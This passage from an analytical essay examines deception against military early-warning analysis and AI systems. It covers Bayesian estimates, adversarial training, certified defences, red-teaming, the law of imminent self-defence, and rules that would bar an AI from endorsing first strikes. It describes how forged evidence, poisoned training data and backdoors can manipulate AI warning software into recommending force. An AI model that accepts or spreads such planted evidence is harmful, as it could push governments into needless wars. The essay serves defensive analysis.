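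But Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended, and they chose the probabilities themselves. Raising the estimated probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 per cent takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 500. Their matrix has eighteen items, and if these were independent, they would need an average ratio of only 1.4 in favour of an ambush. With an average of 1.2, the estimate would reach only 72 per cent. The matrix also includes a scout plane's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, about two hours before dive-bombers sank three Japanese carriers.

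A simple count of the evidence, without the network, gave a much less dramatic result. Nine items favoured an ambush and seven counted against it, while eight items favoured the plan that Japan expected the Americans to follow and nine counted against it. These counts would have justified reviewing the operation, but not confidence that the Americans were waiting.

Japanese planners had considered an ambush. During war games in May, someone suggested that American carriers might appear on the fleet's flank, and the umpire overruled the suggestion. The planners considered the explanations one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence, which is the mistake the method is supposed to prevent.

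### Whether the method improves judgement

Experiments with analysts have been disappointing. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked people to investigate an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour an early explanation only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared British analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the error by 61 per cent with a simple statistical correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaging them across analysts.

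Neither task had an opponent planting evidence, so these results don't settle whether a deception column helps against a real deceiver, but they make it unwise to assume that it will. If every analyst has read the same forged order, they will all err in the same direction, and averaging their judgments won't correct the error. The experiment could not have revealed this weakness, since no evidence was forged.

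### Protecting the data and the software

Some defences try to keep false evidence out of the estimate or to keep it from having too much influence. Tracing reports to a common origin prevents copies of a planted story from counting as separate evidence. This also works against masking. Suppose Westmark's estimate stands at 70 per cent and ten outlets repeat a story that Eastmark's reservists are going home, each with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.5. The story lowers the estimate to 4 per cent if it is counted ten times, but only to 61 per cent if it is counted once.

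Tracing depends on accurate information about where reports came from. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues tested failed when a language model reworded the text, and wrongly merging independent reports would help a masker. Agents' reports are easier to trace because a service can give each agent a permanent code number. Analysts can then see that two reports came from the same person without learning who it is, which the KGB's RYAN unit apparently could not do.

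Authenticated sensors make it possible to detect altered files. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from each image and the time it was taken. Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering a similar check on their navigation messages in 2025, but the ship-tracking system that carried false positions for HMS Defender has none. The check detects an intruder's changes to a picture, whether they add tanks to fake an attack or remove them to hide one. It does not detect inflatable pontoons, because the camera signs its pictures of them like any others. If the software discards every image that fails the check, an opponent could also hide an attack by corrupting genuine images. A failed check should therefore prompt another look at the place in the picture.

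Adversarial training makes a classifier learn from altered images. At each step the developer finds the small change δ that does most harm, then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the error on the changed image:

minimise over w: average of [ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network on small colour photographs altered to fool it. This raised its accuracy under a strong attack from about 4 per cent to roughly 50, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95 per cent to 87. A warning system would need training on both disguised launchers and fake ones. If developers show it many disguised launchers and no fake ones, it may become too ready to report a launcher, which would help someone trying to provoke a false alarm.

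A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had a classifier label many copies of an image with random noise added and took the most common answer. If that answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds for changes up to a size of:

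R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99 per cent, R is 0.58. An attacker could reach that limit by changing the brightness of one pixel by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. A painted patch changes the image far more. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends specifically against patches by masking parts of the image in turn. It correctly classified 62 per cent of a large set of photographs with a guarantee against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. Such a guarantee works equally well against hiding and faking, but no certificate applies to a decoy, because a decoy is a real object rather than an alteration of the image.

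In red-team tests, skilled people are paid to attack the system, which reveals weaknesses that the other defences leave. In 2025 DARPA began a programme called SABER to build such a team for military AI, starting with autonomous ground and air vehicles. For a warning system, the team would need to try both faking attack preparations and hiding real ones. It would also need to mix its fakes with records of real preparations, because otherwise the developers could pass the test by making the software treat everything as fake.

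### Making the other side reveal more

An analyst can prompt an enemy to reveal evidence. Before Midway, American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. The U.S. Navy's *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence, Decisive Action* recounts that Jasper Holmes, an intelligence officer, proposed sending a false message that Midway was having trouble distilling water. A Japanese transmission soon reported that AF was short of water. This was strong evidence that AF was Midway, because such a report would have been very unlikely if AF were anywhere else.

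The trick worked because Japan did not know that the Americans could read its messages. An opponent who knew could have sent the expected reply and led the Americans to defend the wrong island.

R. V. Jones, a British scientist in wartime intelligence, recommended planned experiments of this kind for exposing deception. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have staged a feint towards Australia in late May to see whether the carriers it could hear on the radio responded. Between two countries still at peace, however, a feint would itself be a false sign of attack, so Westmark's feint might expose the forgery but also frighten Eastmark into a real mobilisation.

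It would be safer for Westmark to ask Eastmark to move its bridging equipment back fifty kilometres, which would barely inconvenience a peaceful government but would delay an attacker by days. Suppose Eastmark would agree 70 per cent of the time if it had no plan to attack and 10 per cent of the time if it did. If Westmark had put the probability of an attack at 70 per cent, agreement would lower it to 25 per cent and refusal would raise it to 88. A proud government might refuse for reasons unrelated to war, so Westmark should decide beforehand how much weight to give a refusal. An attacker could also comply just enough to mislead, as Egypt did in 1973 when it announced the release of 20,000 reservists. The request helps against masking only if Westmark can check that the equipment moved and stayed away.

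Sending a person to look is another way to get evidence that someone faking material online cannot supply. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) proposes that soldiers and academics in the field write structured reports for the American military's AI systems, because AI-generated material is filling the internet. He does not report a trial of this. Someone who walked up to the pontoons would find out at once that they were inflatable, but a host can control what a visitor to a barracks sees.

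A hotline is especially useful against provocation by a third party, because the accused government knows that the evidence is false and wants to prove it. On 8 June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces watching the aircraft could then compare this explanation with the flight path. If a government simply trusts reassurance given over the hotline, however, the hotline makes it easier to mask a real attack, since an attacker will give reassurance too. If Westmark asked Eastmark about a forged order, it would also reveal which of Eastmark's networks it can read.

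Waiting gives the other checks time to work, but it doesn't hinder an adversary who is hiding preparations for a real attack. A government can reduce that risk by dispersing its aircraft and sheltering its commanders while it waits, which also weakens the case for striking first. These steps shouldn't look like preparations for an attack of its own.

### When suspicion backfires

All this advice makes analysts more suspicious, which can also do harm. Heuer describes ten cases from Whaley's research in which detailed war plans, five fabricated and five genuine, reached the enemy before an attack. The victims knew that plans could be faked, but they still believed all five fabrications and rejected four of the five genuine plans. Ten cases are far too few to establish a rule, and historians may be more likely to record mistakes.

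Heuer's explanation is that suspicion lowers an analyst's trust in all the evidence, so the analyst relies on existing beliefs instead. Reports that contradict those beliefs then seem the most suspicious. If the deception was built around what the victim already thinks, as most are, the victim will reject the true reports and believe the false ones. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an attack. The visit went ahead, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

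A suspicion of deception is also hard to disprove, because nearly any fact can fit it. The CIA spent years trying to determine whether Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, was a plant, as some officers believed. An analyst who follows the advice never to reject deception for lack of evidence can avoid this problem only by making the deception explanation predict something. In the river table, it predicts that no ammunition trains will appear. Trains would appear in 90 per cent of real attacks but only 10 per cent of fakes, so if they do appear, the chance of attack rises to 96 per cent.

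Even this safeguard can fail if the starting level of suspicion is too high. If Westmark had initially assumed a 50 per cent chance of fakery, the same trains would have brought its estimate of the chance of attack to only 51 per cent, and the alarm would not have sounded.

An opponent can create that level of suspicion deliberately. Heuer notes that a watch office expects to see whatever its staff have trained to look for, which makes it hard to lull directly. A deceiver may do better to provoke several false alerts first, so that people are sceptical of the next one. Faking signs of an attack then helps to hide a real one, and a government that treats exposing the first few fakes as a success may be doing what the attacker wants.

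The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed a different correction after studying five surprise attacks. In each, a long-held belief about what the enemy would do had outweighed specific reports of preparations, so he wanted analysts to give such reports more weight. Heuer replied that Ben-Zvi had not counted the cases in which analysts rightly dismissed alarming reports as bluff or manoeuvres, and that giving every report more weight would cause more false alarms.

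Heuer preferred to have a separate staff argue for deception, so that one analyst would not have to build the strongest case both for and against it. He did not want that staff to become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate, whom colleagues would soon learn to ignore. A language model could now write the case for deception every morning at almost no cost, but analysts would find such a routine argument even easier to ignore.

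## The law of imminent attack and the rule an AI should follow

None of these checks removes all doubt, so a government may have to decide whether to strike first based on evidence that could be false. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use that right before the attack begins.

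### How close an attack must be

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may use force in self-defense only after an attack has started, though some lawyers count an attack as started once missiles are in the air. A forecast cannot meet this test, however high the probability it gives, because it concerns an attack that has not started.

A looser test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) report that various states and scholars accept that a state may strike before it is attacked in those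 conditions. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, says this is still debated. He argues that if the law allows such strikes at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that no time remains for anything but force. He finds no legal basis for a strike to prevent an attack that is merely possible.

Westmark's software recommends air strikes when it estimates a 60 per cent chance of attack within a week. An attack with those odds is far from unavoidable, and a week is long enough to telephone Eastmark. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would solve only part of the problem, because a high probability of attack does not show that only force could prevent it. Webster's formula also makes a strike appear more lawful the less time seems to remain, which helps a provoker, who will put tomorrow's date in the forged order to hurry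 the minister.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test for attacks by armed groups. Imminence would depend on how immediate and probable the threat is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether the state could stop it later with less collateral damage. The state would not need to know where the attack would happen, provided it had a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Critics replied that he had treated the opinions of a few powerful states as law for everyone.

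Others have since applied his factors to states. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that Israel could regard an Iranian nuclear attack as imminent before Iran had produced a warhead. A related test would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", even if the attack is some way off. Roscini cites the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who rejected that test in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran.

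A model could contribute more under Bethlehem's test than under Webster's, because the probability of an attack is one of Bethlehem's factors. But weighing probability against harm resembles the threshold rule, under which a terrible enough attack justifies action even if it is very unlikely. Bethlehem proposed no such rule, and his demand for an objective basis should rule out a strike on a 1 per cent chance. If software followed the threshold rule, a provoker would benefit from faking the worst attack imaginable, because weaker evidence could then justify a strike.

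Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would go further and let AI lawfully authorise force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. They call this position controversial. Their proposal would rely on AI most in the early stage of a threat, when fakes are easiest to produce.

### Whether a model's score could be enough

None of these tests sets a percentage for how likely an attack must be. Deeks and colleagues doubt that software can yet predict a conventional attack reliably, because it learns from correlations and there have been few recognised armed attacks since 1945. Those few differ so much that data from one may be of little use in predicting another. States also threaten force without meaning to use it, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s.

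Someone also has to turn the disputed legal concept of imminence into code. Deeks and colleagues expect a state that interprets self-defence broadly to train its software on different examples than a cautious state would, and to build in its preconceptions about its rivals. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that such design choices fix legal interpretations in military software during peacetime. A legal adviser who wants a strict definition of imminence therefore has to raise it with the designers in peacetime, because in a crisis the minister may see only the software's score.

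A bare statement that an attack is 90 per cent likely would also tempt officials to act on a number whose origin they don't understand. Deeks and colleagues want the software to list the evidence behind the number, such as images of troop movements and the rival's past behaviour. Leaders could then add what they know and notice what is missing. This only partly protects against deception, because a forged order looks as convincing as a real one in such a list unless the list also includes who could have forged it.

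A court might want even stronger evidence. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after one of its warships hit a mine in the Gulf. It later told the International Court of Justice that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. In its 2003 judgment the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The United States had the burden of proof, and the court rejected its self-defence argument. That dispute concerned an explosion that had already happened, and a court would probably doubt a forecast at least as much.

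### Striking in good faith on forged evidence

In the river story, Westmark's minister honestly believes that Eastmark is about to cross. Whether that belief excuses the air strikes is unsettled. The UN's International Law Commission did not include mistake in its list of circumstances that can excuse a state.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively argued that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot defensive reaction. Some state practice supports this. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several governments seemed to agree. But Milanovic limits the excuse to conditions like Webster's. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had minutes, Westmark's minister had a few hours and could have sent a drone to the wood.

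Other lawyers would excuse fewer mistakes. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that a mistaken use of force may still be unlawful. It cites the oil platforms judgment, in which the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", and the commission's commentary on countermeasures, the non-military retaliation, such as trade restrictions, that states may use against a wrongdoer. A state that takes countermeasures on a wrong assessment does so at its own risk, and it would be odd if the law were more forgiving about mistaken force. *The Downing of Flight PS752*, on the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down by mistake in 2020, proposes strict liability, which would make the state responsible however careful it had been. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*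 (2026) finds that the law on force already depends more on effects than on intentions, and argues that AI strengthens this trend because it is hard to establish what an opaque system "intended".

Part of the disagreement is over whether a mistake would justify an attack or only excuse it. The legal scholar Vidmar separates justifications, which make an act lawful, from excuses, which leave it wrongful but relieve the person or state that did it of responsibility. If the forged order justified Westmark's air strikes, Eastmark would have no right to defend itself against them, even though it had planned no attack. Treating the mistake as an excuse avoids that result and seems to fit better. But Vidmar points out that states do not have to submit to any central court that could weigh excuses case by case. In practice, Westmark would have to persuade other governments to accept its excuse, probably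 while the war was still going on.

Deeks and colleagues hold that a state answers for its algorithms as it does for its officials, and that it has to test the algorithms, know their accuracy and limits, and keep supervising them. A state that did all this could still get a decision wrong without being legally responsible. But a state that had never tested its software against deception would have trouble defending its mistake as reasonable, because the danger is publicly known. In 2018, Deeks and colleagues described an attacker who uses fake communications, forged video and automated social-media accounts to raise a victim's risk scores and start a war between the victim and a third state.

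Testing alone would not show that Westmark's mistake was reasonable. If somebody poisoned the training data before the tests, other governments could ask why the tests missed it, though a well-made backdoor can pass a routine test. If an intruder changed the software after the tests, they would ask how well Westmark had secured it. A forged order on Eastmark's network involves no fault in Westmark's software, so whether the mistake was reasonable would depend on how hard the minister tried to check the order.

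It is also unclear how far the third state that forged the document is responsible. Planting a document is probably not a use of force in itself, but the case against that state is stronger if it could foresee the air strikes.

### A ban on endorsing first strikes

Designers who want an AI to refuse to take part in aggression must choose a rule for it to follow. An army may write the rule, or a company may build it into a model that the army buys. On 26 March 2026, a US federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic, which makes Claude, a "supply chain risk". Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, sees the dispute as a sign that privately designed systems now help set the conditions under which armies use force.

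The simplest rule is that the AI never endorses a first strike, though it could still raise an alarm, recommend moving aircraft to safety or argue against a strike. Supporters of this rule can argue that a first strike is rarely if ever lawful, and that software cannot reliably tell a real imminent attack from a good fake. They must also claim that a needless war is worse than the harm a correct first strike would prevent. That claim is plausible for a country whose forces would survive a surprise attack, but much less plausible for a small country that a single attack could destroy.

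Under this rule, the forged order and the inflatable pontoons might push Westmark's score to 99 per cent without the AI recommending that Westmark bomb anything. The provoker could still cause a mobilisation, and Eastmark would react to it, as Israel reacted to Egypt's in 1967.

A cleverer provoker would make it look as if an attack had already begun, because a reply to an attack isn't a first strike. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over computers in another country and launches a cyberattack from them, which causes real damage but makes the wrong country look responsible. The rule therefore has to require proof that an attack happened and proof of who carried it out. The attack itself is easier to establish than an enemy's intentions, because Westmark's own people can inspect a damaged power station, but identifying the culprit may take weeks.

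The ban does not make the AI worse at noticing masked preparations. If the AI recognizes that the autumn exercise is cover for an attack, Westmark still gets a warning, but the AI does not advise it to strike while Eastmark's bridging equipment is vulnerable. An attacker that knew about the ban might be less afraid to assemble its forces, although Westmark's ministers could still order a strike without the software's approval.

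### An exception for strong evidence

A more permissive rule would let the AI endorse a first strike when there is strong evidence that an attack is imminent. This fits Webster's formula and avoids the case where refusing leads to thousands of deaths. It assumes that some evidence is strong enough, and that the AI can recognise it even when a skilled opponent has tried to fake it.

The second assumption is the weak one. Suppose the rule requires an estimate of 95 per cent. In the earlier crisis example, where somebody attempts a provoking deception in 10 per cent of quiet weeks and half the attempts succeed, three agreeing reports raise the estimate to only 47 per cent. The estimate would reach 95 per cent only if more than 97 in 100 attempts failed.

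In this crisis, an AI that properly allowed for deception would therefore never use its exception, while one that ignored deception would use it whenever the provoker supplied the right evidence. The provoker would try to trigger the exception, and could use a list of the required evidence as instructions for the forgery unless the list included a source that no outsider could reach.

A government that wants a war could also fake reports of an imminent attack to trigger the exception in its own software. Under a ban, it would gain nothing from such reports, though it could still fake reports that an attack had already happened.

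The same list would help an attacker hide. If the AI required evidence of ammunition trains before endorsing a strike, Eastmark would only need to keep the trains out of sight. Westmark would then lose its chance to strike first, as it would under a ban. The greater danger is that the minister might take "not enough evidence for a strike" to mean that no attack was coming.

### Reporting without recommending

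The AI could instead report evidence and leave every recommendation to people. The argument for this is that leaders, unlike software, are accountable for a war, and that they judge better from evidence than from the AI's conclusion. This assumes that software can present evidence without steering the reader, which is doubtful.

Roscini distinguishes descriptive systems, which organise data, from predictive ones, which forecast, and prescriptive ones, which recommend a course of action. A report-only rule clearly excludes prescriptive systems, but whether it should allow predictive ones is harder to say. If everyone in the ministry knows that the threshold for a strike is 60 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent is effectively a recommendation to strike. Even a purely descriptive system has to show some information first, and that order may influence the decision. Deeks and colleagues think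 states are unlikely to hand the final decision on war to a computer, but they worry that a small error in one algorithm will feed into the next, until people are choosing among options that software has already narrowed.

The chatbot was wrong about the Chinese ship's cargo, and that factual error nearly led to an armed boarding, so a rule against recommendations might have changed nothing. A forged order can likewise frighten a minister even if the AI gives no advice. The minister would have a better chance of spotting the provocation if the AI reported who could have faked each item and what evidence is missing.

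The rule works worst against masking. An accurate report that forty thousand troops are at the river, as they are every October, would reassure the minister, and a system that may not recommend anything cannot suggest a second look at the warehouses. That seems too much to give up for neutrality. Westmark could forbid the AI to endorse first strikes and require it to show the evidence, but still let it recommend further checks and shelter for Westmark's aircraft. This would give a provoker less to exploit than the exception does, and would help a masker less than a ban on all recommendations.

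### The fear of falling behind

The usual objection to any such rule is that the enemy will not adopt it. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior US defence official from the Obama years, who warned that robots forced to wait for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not have to wait. He was talking about combat, where seconds matter, but the argument also applies to first strikes. If Eastmark's software will endorse a first strike and Westmark's will not, Eastmark may destroy Westmark's aircraft on the ground.

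But a system that an opponent can easily provoke is also a disadvantage, because others can then decide which wars its owner fights. In the earlier example of three sources, a provoker caused about 2,500 false unanimous alarms in a million weeks, compared with 857 true ones. Westmark's threshold implies that a needless strike does 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. A state that ignored deception and struck at every such alarm would therefore prevent 857 units of harm and cause about 3,750, so it would do better never to strike first.

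If nobody tried to provoke it, the same state would be better off. There are few clear historical cases of attempted provocation, which supports the objection. But rivals had less reason to try when governments hesitated and argued before acting, and they would have more reason to provoke a state known to strike on its software's assessment.

The objection remains strong where a first strike could decide the war, though dispersing aircraft and protecting command posts would weaken the objection. Restraint may also calm a rival that fears being struck first, but only if the rival believes the restraint is real, and Eastmark cannot inspect the rules in Westmark's software.

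### What governments have promised

Official statements mostly aim to keep the final decision in human hands. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and Deeks and colleagues note that the 2012 version did not apply to autonomous cyber operations.

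The United States also published a legally non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, described in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The declaration asks states to test such systems rigorously and to train their users to resist automation bias. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which would include the design and testing of a warning system.

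A minister ordered Westmark's air strikes, so a rule keeping a person in charge would not have prevented them. The Pentagon's directive would not have covered Westmark's warning software, because it applies to weapons that select and attack targets, and the software only estimated whether someone else was about to attack.
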